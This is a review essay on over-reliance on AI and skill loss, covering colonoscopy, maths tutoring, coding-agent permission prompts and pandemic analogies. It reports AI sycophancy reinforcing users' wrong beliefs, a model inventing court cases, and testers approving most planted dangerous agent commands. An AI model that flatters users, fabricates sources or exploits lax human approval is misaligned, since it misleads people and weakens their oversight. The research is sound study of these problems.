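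It would be unfair to blame the people who did not ask the AI, because it was wrong half the time. Someone who always followed it would have scored about 50 per cent, barely more than the 46 per cent or so that people scored alone. If the AI had been right 95 per cent of the time, people answering alone would still have scored about 46 per cent, while following it would have given them 95. Whether it is sensible to ignore an AI depends on how accurate it is, and people often have no way of knowing that.

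### What language models change

A hospital dose-checking program gives the same kind of output every time, and its manufacturer can measure how often it is wrong. A language model explains its answers in fluent prose, attempts almost any task, responds to objections and often agrees with the person using it. It may also be good at one task and poor at another that looks similar, so no single error rate describes its reliability.

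The best evidence on reliance concerns the explanations that models give. Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested 308 people and found that adding an explanation made them rely more on the model's answers, whether right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the model cited sources or when its explanation contradicted itself, so an explanation can help readers who examine it notice an error.

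A confident tone probably has a similar effect. In *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI*, Ibrahim and colleagues review research in which signs of uncertainty changed how much people over-relied, and add that readers take a plain statement as a confident one. A model therefore sounds as sure when it wrongly writes "the capital of Australia is Sydney" as when it correctly writes "the capital of Australia is Canberra".

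It is less clear whether people over-rely because a chatbot seems human. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats cognitive surrender as an especially serious consequence of misplaced trust in AI, but notes that Shaw and Nave did not test whether human-like cues cause it. They gave everyone the same assistant. A test would have to compare a friendly chatbot with one that gave the same answers in a flat, mechanical style.

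Sycophancy, the tendency of an AI to agree with its user, is also mainly a suspected cause of over-reliance. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that it reinforces what people already believe and discourages them from checking, and they cite evidence that training a model on human ratings can make it more agreeable. This effect is plausible, but the usual experiments cannot detect it because they count how often people change their answers when the AI disagrees with them. If a man wrongly believes that his chest pain is indigestion and the chatbot agrees, he has no reason to change his answer, so the experiment records no over-reliance.

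Variation in a model's abilities across tasks may matter more than either. Ibrahim and colleagues cite research showing that people struggle to predict how a model will do on one task from its success on another. They also describe lawyers who filed a court brief containing six cases that a language model had invented. A lawyer who has seen a chatbot summarise a contract well has some reason to trust it with contracts, but not with finding precedents. The consultants faced a similar difficulty with GPT-4. No experiment described here compared an aid whose accuracy varies by task with one that is equally accurate throughout, so how much over-reliance this causes is uncertain.

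### Measuring reliance on a conversation

The measures in the email example assume that a person has an answer, sees the AI's answer and then chooses between them. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that this rarely describes how people use a language model. Someone planning a move to another city may ask ten questions, accept some facts, reject a suggestion and adopt the chatbot's framing of the choice without noticing. A researcher cannot identify a single moment of decision in such a conversation or mark one answer as correct.

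Researchers have proposed several measures of reliance. When a person edits a draft written by AI, they can calculate the edit distance, which is the number of changes between the draft and the final version, divided by the draft's length. If a manager changes 10 words in a 200-word draft, the edit distance is 5 per cent, and she has relied on the draft heavily. But this doesn't show whether her reliance was justified. She may have saved an hour by keeping a good draft, or she may have kept a mistake, such as the wrong date for a meeting.

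They therefore also recommend judging reliance by its outcome. By this definition, a person over-relies if she uses the model and does not achieve what she wanted. She under-relies if she fails without the model but would have succeeded with it. Researchers can then study reliance on a model for career advice or a business plan, where there is no answer key. But the definition also counts bad luck as over-reliance. A jobseeker who follows the model's sound advice and loses out to a stronger candidate would count as over-relying, even though she made no error and might have done no better on her own.

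Their most informative proposal, at least for factual tasks, is to plant errors in answers and record whether people check them. Researchers can then see who opened the source, who asked a follow-up question and who accepted the answer without checking it. This would help settle whether Shaw and Nave's participants had stopped thinking.

There is little evidence from outside the laboratory. Ibrahim and colleagues had three language models label 1,339 entries in a public database of AI incidents. They found that reports involving over-reliance had increased as AI use spread, but had remained a fairly steady share of the total. Like the pilots' confidential reports, these entries show that over-reliance happens but not how often. The researchers accept that documented harms are often isolated cases, and attribute this partly to the lack of good measures. That is a fair reason to build better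 measures, but it isn't evidence that the problem is large.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is similarly cautious, saying that early evidence suggests reliance on AI tools can weaken critical thinking and encourage automation bias. "Early" is a reasonable description because most of the experiments lasted under two hours and used errors that researchers had planted.

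### Approving what an agent does

AI agents can act as well as advise. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, writes software, runs commands and changes files on a person's computer. In its most cautious setting, it asks the user to approve each action before taking it. A programmer may see dozens or hundreds of these requests in a day.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. It also reports that 62 per cent of users have at some time switched the prompts off or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, which control the computer directly. Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that human review works badly.

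A high approval rate alone doesn't show over-reliance. If only 1 command in 1,000 is dangerous, a careful user who rejects only the dangerous ones will approve 99.9 per cent. Users who reject 3 per cent may be rejecting mostly safe commands, often because they want the work done another way.

Better evidence comes from an experiment for which Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers, who believed they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. Testers blocked about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

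The testers worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, so they had little to lose from a destructive command. That may explain part of the low overall figure, but it does not explain the decline, because the stakes were the same throughout a session. The decline resembles Parasuraman and Manzey's loop, in which each unchecked action that turns out to be harmless makes the next check less likely. The decline may also look steeper than it was for any individual if testers who clicked through quickly reached their fiftieth prompt more often than careful ones.

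### Complacency or earned trust?

Experienced users of Claude Code check individual actions less than new users do. In an Anthropic study from February 2026, described in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions when they were new, and in more than 40 per cent after about 750 sessions. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of work steps compared with 5 per cent for new users.

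Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users approve each step in advance and seldom interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong. If experienced users had simply stopped paying attention, they would probably have interrupted less. But an interruption comes after the agent has started to act, so it is a worse safeguard against the deletion of a customer database than against a badly designed web page. The figures also don't show how many mistakes users failed to interrupt.

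Some of the increase may have little to do with trust. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of Anthropic's study, notes that manual approval is the default setting, so some people may have wanted more automation from the start and taken time to change the settings.

Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3 per cent of its individual actions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), based on about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, similarly found that people made, on average, about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 per cent of the decisions about how to do it. A shop owner who asks for a stock-control program knows whether it should count returned goods, but may have no opinion about how the code stores them. It is hard to call her complacent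 for concentrating on the decisions she knows about.

People with more expertise in the task also delegated more. Each instruction from an expert led to about 12 actions by the agent, compared with 5 for a novice. Yet 28 to 33 per cent of sessions with users rated intermediate or above ended in success backed by firm evidence, such as passing tests, compared with 15 per cent for novices. The sessions compared involved similar kinds of work and similar estimated value, so experts were not simply choosing easier jobs.

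This is consistent with earned trust, since people who delegated carelessly should have had worse results. But a language model rated both the user's expertise and the session's success from the same transcript. It counted correcting the agent as a sign of expertise, and such corrections may be easier to make when a session is going well. The study also did not track the software after the session ended, when hidden faults might appear.

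A user who stops reading prompts may be making a reasonable choice. Suppose 1 command in 10,000 is dangerous and reading each one takes five seconds. A person who reads them all spends about 14 hours for every dangerous command she stops. That is far too long if the command would erase a folder she can restore from a backup, but well worth it if the command would erase her employer's financial records. Trust in the agent is justified when people check less where mistakes do little harm and keep checking where mistakes could do serious harm. The usage data do not distinguish between these cases. The testers' failure to stop clearly dangerous commands suggests that many people do not distinguish between them either when they respond to individual prompts.

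### When errors become rare

Newer models make fewer mistakes on many tasks, so people are more often right to follow them. Anthropic's data are consistent with this. The share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33 to 19 per cent in seven months, although people had also started using it for other kinds of work.

A more accurate system can make over-reliance more common while reducing the harm it does. Suppose a person asks an older model and a newer one 1,000 questions each, and checks the newer one's answers much less because they are usually right.

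| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 200 | 20 |
| Share of them she catches | 50% | 10% |
| Wrong answers she follows | 100 | 18 |

Her rate of over-reliance, measured as the share of wrong answers she follows, has risen from 50 to 90 per cent, but she has acted on far fewer mistakes. An experimenter who planted an error would correctly find her much less careful than before. However, she would be worse off with the newer model only if each mistake she followed did more than five times as much harm as before.

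That could happen. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that errors become harder to detect as models improve, because the wrong answers look more convincing. An invented court case with a plausible name and date is more dangerous than an obviously absurd one. People also give more important work to a system that has worked well for them. In the seven months that Anthropic studied, the estimated value of the average Claude Code task rose by 27 per cent. The estimate is coarse, and the increase is far less than fivefold, but the period was short.

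## Does working with AI weaken people's skills?

High-school pupils who practised maths with an unrestricted chatbot scored 17 per cent lower in an exam without it than pupils who had practised alone. The evidence is less clear on whether AI makes experts worse at work they already know how to do. After four Polish clinics introduced AI, their doctors found fewer growths when working without it than they had before, but doctors in Norway did about as well after a period of using AI as before it.

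People may do badly without an AI because they have lost a skill, because they never learned it, or because they still have it but try less hard just after the help disappears. A single test score doesn't show which of these happened. Many experiments compare people who practised with AI to people who practised alone. If the AI group scores lower, that does not show that anyone got worse, as Trattner (2026) points out in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*. Suppose two groups both score 50 out of 100 on Monday. If the group that practised alone scores 70 on Friday and the group that practised with AI scores 60, the AI group has improved half as much but has not got worse.

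### Experienced doctors in Poland

During a colonoscopy, AI software can mark possible adenomas on the doctor's screen as they come into view. In a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials, this software raised the share of examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma by 8.1 percentage points.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, examined how doctors who regularly used AI in colonoscopies performed without it. Four Polish clinics had installed the software in late 2021 for a trial. It came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared examinations from the three months or so before installation with those from AI-free days in the three months after. They left out each clinic's first 100 examinations after installation, when the doctors were still getting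 used to the software.

The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of almost 28 years' experience. They found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of patients (226 of 795) before they began using the software and in 22.4 per cent (145 of 648) on days without it afterwards. Chance is unlikely to explain this fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), though the true fall could be small.

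The trial randomly assigned patients to AI or no AI by the date of their examination, but it did not randomly assign doctors to start using AI. All 19 doctors started at about the same time, so anything else that changed between autumn and winter could have caused the drop in detection. The later patients were slightly younger, which makes adenomas less likely, and more of them were men, which makes adenomas more likely. Adjusting for age and sex made little difference. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.69, equivalent to a drop in the detection rate from 28.4 per cent to about 21.5 per cent. The researchers did not know why 37 per cent of the patients had come for an examination, so they could not adjust for those patients' reasons. COVID-19 may also have affected who came that winter.

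The doctors were busier too. They performed 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI but not the first 100 at each clinic. Tired or hurried doctors might miss more adenomas whether or not they had used AI. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, cautioned against concluding that AI alone had caused the fall. A comparison group of doctors who never received the software would have helped separate its effect from those of season and workload.

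The doctors may have missed mainly the less dangerous growths. The average number of advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, was about 0.06 per examination in both periods. Doctors found cancer in 6 patients before the software arrived and in 8 afterwards. But advanced adenomas and cancers were too rare to rule out a moderate change.

If using AI did cause the fall, trials of this kind may exaggerate how much the software helps. Suppose a doctor finds adenomas in 28 per cent of patients before AI arrives. Afterwards, she finds them in 30 per cent with AI and 22 per cent without it. A trial comparing her results with and without AI would show a gain of 8 percentage points, although her detection rate with AI is only 2 points higher than it was before AI arrived.

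### The Norwegian follow-up

Sánchez searched for direct evidence that medical AI causes deskilling and found only the Polish study. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) has since come closest to repeating that study. Thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table shows the share of examinations in which the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more (a polyp is a growth that may or may not be an adenoma).

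| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. They still seemed to do better after losing it than before they had it, but the three who had found polyps least often at the start performed few of the examinations in the last phase, which raised the group's average. The improvement almost disappeared when the researchers adjusted for which doctor performed each examination. The experienced doctors did about the same throughout. Their odds of finding a polyp were 7 per cent lower after AI than before, with a confidence interval from 24 per cent lower to 12 per cent higher. The interval excludes a loss as large as the Polish study's central estimate of 31 per cent, but a smaller loss is still possible.

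Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing explains the different results. When researchers measured their unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. In an experiment that Pedersen and colleagues cite, doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when they used AI. The Polish doctors might have carried this habit into their AI-free days, and the Norwegians might have lost it by then. If so, the Polish doctors were searching less thoroughly but could still recognise an adenoma when they saw one, which is closer to complacency than to deskilling.

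The choice of measure may also matter. If the Polish doctors missed mainly small adenomas, a study that counts only polyps of at least 5 millimetres would not detect the same problem.

The Norwegian study also lacked a comparison group, which makes the results for the less experienced doctors especially hard to interpret. Their examinations after AI took place, on average, about two years after they joined the study, and doctors at that stage may improve with ordinary practice, so AI could have slowed their learning without leaving them worse than when they started. Three doctors each contributed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, so the study could also easily have missed a modest change.

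Pedersen and colleagues describe another study, by Okumura and colleagues (2026), in which doctors' unaided detection did not decline during the three years after AI was introduced. The same objection applies, since doctors gain experience in that time with or without AI. Together, the studies make a large and lasting loss of skill less likely, but they do not rule out a temporary loss or slower learning.

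### Pupils practising maths

The evidence about learners is stronger because researchers have randomly assigned them to practise with or without AI. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, studied about 1,000 high-school pupils over one semester. According to the summary in *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026), pupils with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did 48 per cent better in practice than pupils without AI, but 17 per cent worse in exams taken without AI. These are relative differences, so a pupil who would have scored 60 marks after practising without AI would score about 50 after practising with it.

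Some pupils instead used a guided tutor, a version of the chatbot that gave hints but withheld the answers. According to Trattner, this largely avoided the harm. That is a modest result for a tutor, because pupils who practised without any AI avoided the harm too. But both chatbot groups used AI, so the difference between them shows that the loss came from how the unrestricted chatbot helped.

The trial assigned chatbot access at random, so the result cannot be due to weaker pupils choosing to use the chatbot. However, pupils sat each exam in the same session as the practice, so the trial measured how much they had learned by the end of a lesson and did not test how much they remembered months later.

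Rismanchian and colleagues looked for longer-term effects in data from ALEKS, an online maths platform. They compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which students have to work on by moving things around the screen. After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, the time students spent on word problems began to fall relative to the time they spent on graph problems. Over eleven quarters, the relative fall reached 27 per cent among college students, 31 per cent in high school and 9 per cent in middle school. Pupils aged about 10 or 11 showed no detectable change.

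In supervised assessments, which give some idea of what students had learned, their odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25 per cent relative to graph problems over the same period. A fall of that size would lower a 60 per cent chance of a correct answer to about 53 per cent. In unsupervised assessments, the relative odds rose by 85 per cent. The obvious explanation is that students used AI when unsupervised and learned less as a result.

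This evidence is persuasive but indirect, because the researchers did not observe who used AI. The supervised result is based on 6,698 answers, and its confidence interval runs from a 2 per cent to a 44 per cent fall in the odds. The two changes could also have separate causes. For example, if students read less well after the pandemic school closures, their supervised answers to word problems could have got worse while AI improved their unsupervised ones.

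Trattner also describes a working paper by Strömberg and colleagues (2026), who followed 26,811 Chinese secondary pupils for 30 months. After pupils adopted AI, their homework scores rose, their closed-book exam scores fell, and they later did worse in entrance examinations. The pupils chose when to start using AI, so the estimates are valid only if early adopters would otherwise have progressed like pupils who had not yet started. That would not be the case if, for instance, pupils turned to AI when they were already starting to struggle.

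### Programmers learning a new library

Adults learning a professional skill can have the same problem. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with a library (a package of ready-made code) that was new to them, and randomly gave half of them an AI assistant. In a quiz straight afterwards, the group given the assistant averaged 50 per cent and the other group 67 per cent.

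Programmers who mainly asked the assistant to explain things did better than those who had it write the code. But the programmers chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may have been more eager to learn in the first place. The randomized comparison shows only that having the assistant reduced learning on average.

The quiz tested whether the programmers understood the library's concepts, could read code that used it and could find faults in that code. People who supervise AI agents need these skills to recognise a bad change. A programmer who needs the library once may reasonably not care whether she learns it, but one who will spend years checking an agent's work with it has more reason to do the first few tasks herself.

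### Giving up sooner

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested people minutes after they had used AI. In the first experiment, 354 people worked through 12 fraction problems. Some could consult GPT-5, which had been given the answers and would supply them on request. This group then lost access without warning, and everyone tried three more problems alone. The researchers repeated the experiment with 667 people and ran a similar one on reading comprehension with 201.

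| Last three questions | Solved after using AI | Solved without ever having AI | Skipped after using AI | Skipped without ever having AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fractions experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Second fractions experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

All three experiments assigned people at random, but a design mistake in the first probably exaggerated the gap. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems. People who couldn't do fractions could still pass this test if they had the AI. This rule and an attention check together removed 43 of the 163 people without AI but only 6 of the 191 with it, so more of the weakest participants remained in the AI group.

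In the second experiment, the researchers tested everyone before giving anyone AI and used the results to decide whom to exclude. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping was small enough that it could have been due to chance. In the reading experiment, both differences were significant.

Fifteen minutes is too short a time to forget how to add fractions, so the AI group may have solved fewer problems because they had practised less that day or were less willing to make an effort. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, which makes working alone feel harder. It was also easy to give up in the experiments. Pay did not depend on correct answers and there was no penalty for skipping, so participants had less reason to persist than someone doing a tax return.

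In the second experiment, 61 per cent of the people with AI said they had used it mainly to get answers. They solved 65 per cent of the final problems, compared with 76 per cent for people who had asked for hints and 89 per cent for the 37 people who said they had not used the AI at all. People chose how to use the AI, and differences between the people who made each choice probably account for some of the low scores among those who asked for answers. Those who chose not to use the AI did much better than the group who never had it, who solved 77 per cent. Neither group used AI, so that difference must come mostly from the kind of person who declines help. The groups had done similarly on three easy problems at the start, but such a short test would reveal little about their ability or motivation.

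### When help costs something

Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, tried to change how often people asked for AI help by varying its price. They randomly assigned 124 participants to cheap help, expensive help or none. The participants solved puzzles by putting six objects in an order that fitted five clues. Everyone worked alone at first. For the next 20 minutes, the two groups with help could pay to have a simulated AI reveal the correct position of one object at a time. Then everyone worked alone again.

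With practice, the number of objects placed correctly per minute rose by 1.95 for people without AI, 1.66 for those with expensive help and 1.32 for those with cheap help. This fits the idea that easy help slows learning, but the difference between cheap help and none was not significant by the usual standard. At the end, the groups were equally accurate, but the group that had had cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for the group without AI.

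Participants who asked for help went on to place 3.42 objects correctly per minute, compared with 3.86 for those who never asked. Participants chose whether to ask, though, and those who found the puzzles difficult had more reason to. When Wu and colleagues used a statistical model to allow for initial ability, people who spent more of their time working independently improved more, while the number of times they asked for help made no clear difference. Someone who struggles with a puzzle for two minutes before asking may learn more than someone who asks at once, even if both ask only once. But people who struggle for longer may also be more motivated, and the model could not fully separate the effect of motivation from that of the struggle.

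### Doing well with AI and badly without it

Employees who do best with AI may not be the most capable without it. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (October 2026), Li, Bianchi and colleagues found that people who did better with AI tended to do worse without it. They asked people to finish games of Othello, in which two players compete to fill a board with discs of their colour. For the first game, 111 people could talk to an AI coach that would give them the best next move if asked, while another 100 had no AI. Everyone then played two similar games without help.

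People with the coach finished the first game with an average of 27.3 discs out of 64, compared with 21.5 for people without it. In the later games, the two groups did about equally well. But among people who had used the coach, those who did better with it tended to do worse alone. The correlation was −0.31, where −1 would mean that people's rankings with and without the coach were exactly reversed and 0 would mean that they were unrelated.

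These results are consistent because people used the coach differently. Players who often asked for the next move did better in the first game but worse in the later ones, while those who often explained their own thinking had no clear advantage in the first game but did better later. The average therefore showed no loss, even though players who scored higher with the coach tended to do worse in later games.

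Two players, chosen by the researchers as extreme examples, show how large the difference could be. One asked where to play and then typed "now?" four times in a 68-second conversation. This player narrowly won the first game with 33 discs but averaged 24 without help. The other asked about general principles, such as whether to prefer the edges of the board. This player lost the first game with 19 discs but averaged 36 without help, tying for the best result in the study. The second player still described the coach as unhelpful, because it kept suggesting things to think about when the player wanted the best move.

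People chose for themselves whether to explain their thinking or ask for moves, so these habits may reflect existing differences between them. Li and colleagues found that the association remained after they accounted for people's first unaided move and their own rating of their skill, but they acknowledge that these measures were poor predictors of later play. A more attentive player might both talk more about the board and learn more from it, whatever the coach replied.

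People also misjudged the coach's effect on them. After the games they played alone, those who had used the coach rated their success higher than those who had not, although they had played no better. Shaw and Nave's chatbot users were similarly overconfident.

### Workers who kept their gains

Using an AI has made some people better at working without one. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied more than 5,000 customer-support workers at a software company. An AI suggested replies, which the workers could send, edit or ignore. The workers resolved about 15 per cent more problems per hour with the AI, and less experienced workers gained most.

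During the software's occasional outages, workers who had used it still dealt with customers faster than they had before it arrived. The improvement was larger among those who had used it for longer or had followed its suggestions more closely. This suggests that following an AI does not always stop people from learning.

The company introduced the software in stages and did not randomly assign how closely each worker followed its suggestions. Conscientious workers may have paid more attention to the suggestions and also learned faster from ordinary experience. The outages show that workers remembered useful replies from one day to the next, but they were too short to show what would happen if workers lost the AI for a year.

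Other studies have found neither harm nor benefit. Trattner describes an experiment by Karny and colleagues (2024) in which people made a series of decisions in a changing situation. AI helped participants while they had it, but the researchers detected neither a loss nor a lasting benefit in participants' later performance. An experiment can fail to detect a real loss, however, especially if it is small.

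### Why the results differ

The most plausible explanation is that people lose practice at whatever the AI does for them and can learn from whatever it shows them. A pupil who copies the solution to an equation skips the steps that the exam will test. A support worker who reads a good reply, decides whether it suits the customer and sees how the customer responds has practised much of the job. The company's AI had also been trained on the best workers' conversations about similar problems, so a new worker was in effect reading their replies all day.

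Some skills are probably easier to learn from examples than others. A worker who sees a polite way to ask for an account number can use it again the next day, but knowing the answer to one fraction problem won't help a pupil solve the next. This may be why the guided tutor, which made pupils work out the answer, did less harm than the unrestricted chatbot.

The way an AI explains its choices may also affect people's skills. Trattner cites an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues (2025) on recommending exercises. People did better on their own just afterwards if the AI had explained why its choice was better than an alternative, rather than explaining only its own choice. This comparison may show people where their own reasoning went wrong.

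A person's existing skill also matters, because beginners can learn more from a good AI than experts can and have less skill to lose through lack of practice. The support workers fit this pattern, as does the brief improvement among less experienced doctors in Norway. The maths pupils do not, because they were beginners and still learned less with the chatbot. Beginners therefore seem to benefit only if the AI leaves them some of the work.

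The studies disagree partly because they compare different things. Support workers did better than they had in the past, while pupils with the chatbot did worse than pupils who had practised alone. Both results could be true of the same person. A new support worker might improve with AI but might have improved more after the same number of hours with a patient colleague. The puzzle experiment shows how this can happen, since people with help that was easy to get improved a great deal but may still have improved less than people without it.

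### How long the studies lasted

Most of the experiments that best isolate AI's effect are very short, and the longer studies generally compare people who were not randomly assigned to use AI.

| Study | What it compares | Time with AI | When people worked without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Randomly assigned groups | Part of a 10–15 minute session | Immediately afterwards |
| Wu and colleagues | Randomly assigned groups | 20 minutes | Immediately afterwards |
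| Shen and Tamkin | Randomly assigned groups | One session | Immediately afterwards |
| Bastani and colleagues | Randomly assigned groups | Sessions over one semester | At the end of each session |
| Li and colleagues | People with and without AI; people who used it differently | One game | Immediately afterwards |
| Budzyń and colleagues | The same doctors before and after AI arrived | About 3 months | On AI-free days during those months |
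| Pedersen and colleagues | The same doctors before and after using AI | About 70 to 310 examinations each | After the AI was gone |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Workers before and after receiving AI, and workers still waiting for it | Months | During outages |
| Strömberg and colleagues | Pupils who adopted AI at different times | Up to 30 months | In closed-book exams |
| Rismanchian and colleagues | Two types of maths problem over time | Eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release | In supervised assessments |

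A few randomised studies have produced results over longer periods. Liu and colleagues cite a trial by Barcaui (2025) in which undergraduates who had used AI for coursework showed lasting losses of knowledge. In a four-week study by Rani and colleagues (2026), which Trattner describes, people discussed news items with an AI and then judged new ones alone. Their accuracy on the new items fell over the four weeks. But the study had no group that worked without AI throughout, so the decline may have been due to harder items or boredom.

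It is therefore uncertain whether small effects grow with years of use. The Chinese data suggest that they might, because the pupils did worse in entrance examinations after long use. The Norwegian data suggest that any loss among doctors may fade once they stop using AI. These findings do not conflict, since the doctors had stopped while the pupils could go on using it, as most people who use AI at work can.

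## Do the pandemic patterns predict how people will treat AI?

One could have predicted from the pandemic that people would often follow an AI that is wrong, though cockpit experiments had shown much the same in the 1990s. The pandemic is less useful for predicting who will over-rely on AI and when. People who tend to trust technology are probably only slightly more likely to act on its advice. Distrust kept many people from using the NHS app, but AI use has grown despite distrust.

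### The argument from analogy

Some writers already reason from the pandemic to AI. An essay by the BCG Henderson Institute, part of a consultancy, opens with the mixed success of contact tracing apps to make a case about trust in AI. Arguments like this have four steps:

1. During the pandemic, people treated a tool in a certain way.
2. They did so for some reason, such as the cost of obeying it or a lack of feedback.
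3. The same reason applies when people use AI.
4. People will therefore treat AI in the same way, unless something else prevents it.

Pandemic behaviour can help predict how people will treat AI only if we know why they behaved as they did. Suppose a warehouse worker ignored an alert from the NHS app. If he ignored it because isolating would have cost him a week's wages, we can infer little about whether he will follow a chatbot's advice on removing a wine stain, which would not affect his pay. If he ignored it because he thinks computers are usually wrong, he will probably ignore the chatbot too.

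The table applies the argument to five patterns from the pandemic.

| Pandemic evidence | Prediction for AI | What AI studies show | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials believed PCR results over conflicting lateral flow tests | People will follow the source they rank highest, despite contrary evidence | People often adopt a chatbot's wrong answers | The behaviour carries over, perhaps for other reasons |
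| Many app users did not fully isolate when told to | People will accept output that saves effort and evade output that demands it | People often skip checking; nobody has compared welcome advice with burdensome advice | Half supported, half untested |
| Protests quickly ended the exam model and Stanford's vaccine formula | People will soon reject an AI that visibly harms someone | Seeing errors reduces reliance, but not always too far | Mixed for individuals, untested for institutions |
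| Returning pilots found that they had forgotten steps | People will notice a lost skill only when they need it | Some people do worse without AI, and some misjudge how well they did | Plausible but untested |
| Distancing and app use varied with politics and trust in government | Trust in AI will depend on who stands behind it | Party differences vary with the technology | Weak support |

### Believing the highest-ranked source

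The officials who investigated the conflicting results in 2021 ranked PCR above lateral flow tests and explained away the evidence against it. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people would keep following a chatbot with a bad record. Participants answered 30 questions about physics, probability and similar subjects, then discussed five of them with the chatbot. The researchers told it which answer to argue for. Depending on the participant's group, the chatbot was right in all, half or none of the first four conversations.

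When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the reliable assistant 67 per cent of the time and the unreliable one 21 per cent. Without this feedback, they followed the reliable assistant 38 per cent of the time and the unreliable one 48 per cent, so they had not learned which kind they were dealing with. Most people who received false negatives from the Immensa laboratory also got no such feedback.

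The resemblance to the officials is weaker. In two of the four experiments, the last question was the one the participant had felt least sure about. The questions were also hard, and students in a trial run averaged 47 per cent, slightly worse than guessing between the two options. Someone who switches to a chatbot's answer on such a question has little contrary evidence to override, whereas the officials had a laboratory reporting almost no positive results.

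People may rely heavily on AI from the start. In the fourth experiment, participants followed a chatbot's advice 83 per cent of the time and a human adviser's 65 per cent. Across the experiments, reliance was high before the assistant had shown it was accurate, and fell when people saw it make mistakes.

Ranking an aid highest may be enough to make people over-rely on it, but it isn't necessary. Skitka's students knew that their gauges were always accurate and their automated aid was not, yet they usually followed the aid when the two disagreed.

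### Saving effort and avoiding burdens

Accepting an AI's answer without looking at it closely saves a person the effort of checking, while ignoring an app's alert avoids the burden of isolating. AI researchers have mostly studied checking.

The evidence on how people use AI partly fits a wish to save effort. Claude Code users can approve the agent's next action with one key press, and they approve nearly all the actions it proposes. *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence* reports that as a task became harder, people relied increasingly on algorithms over advice from other people. But that could also be good judgement, since people have more reason to seek help with difficult problems.

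*Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* describes an experiment in which people tended to agree with advice whatever its source. They agreed with an algorithm as often as with a human but took longer to accept the algorithm's advice. If people followed algorithms mainly to avoid thinking, we would expect them to accept that advice more quickly.

To test whether people evade burdensome AI advice, researchers would have to compare their responses to it with their responses to equally reliable advice that requires no effort. For example, a chatbot could tell some people with a harmless-looking mole to see a doctor and tell others that they don't need to. None of the experiments described so far made this kind of comparison. The prediction is still plausible, because seeing a doctor is just as tedious whether a person or an AI recommends it.

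### Rejection after visible harm

England withdrew its standardised A-level grades four days after students saw how the model had affected them. The people affected by the missing Excel rows didn't know about them, so nobody protested in time.

Harm leads people to reject a system only if they blame the system for it. The Post Office prosecutions had identifiable victims, but people took them for thieves instead of blaming the system.

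Experiments on algorithm aversion offer some support for the prediction. *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence* notes that Dietvorst's participants avoided an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even in a task where human forecasters made nearly twice as much error. *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* discusses a possible reason, which psychologists call the "perfect automation schema". People who expect a machine to be perfect take any error as a sign that it is fundamentally inadequate, but excuse a person's error as bad luck or a bad day.

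People have reacted more sensibly to errors by chatbots than to errors by forecasting formulas. In the study by Jones and colleagues, participants who received feedback reduced their reliance on an assistant that had always been wrong. In Shaw and Nave's study, participants rejected more wrong answers after feedback without rejecting more right ones. People may expect less of a chatbot than of a forecasting formula, so a mistake surprises them less.

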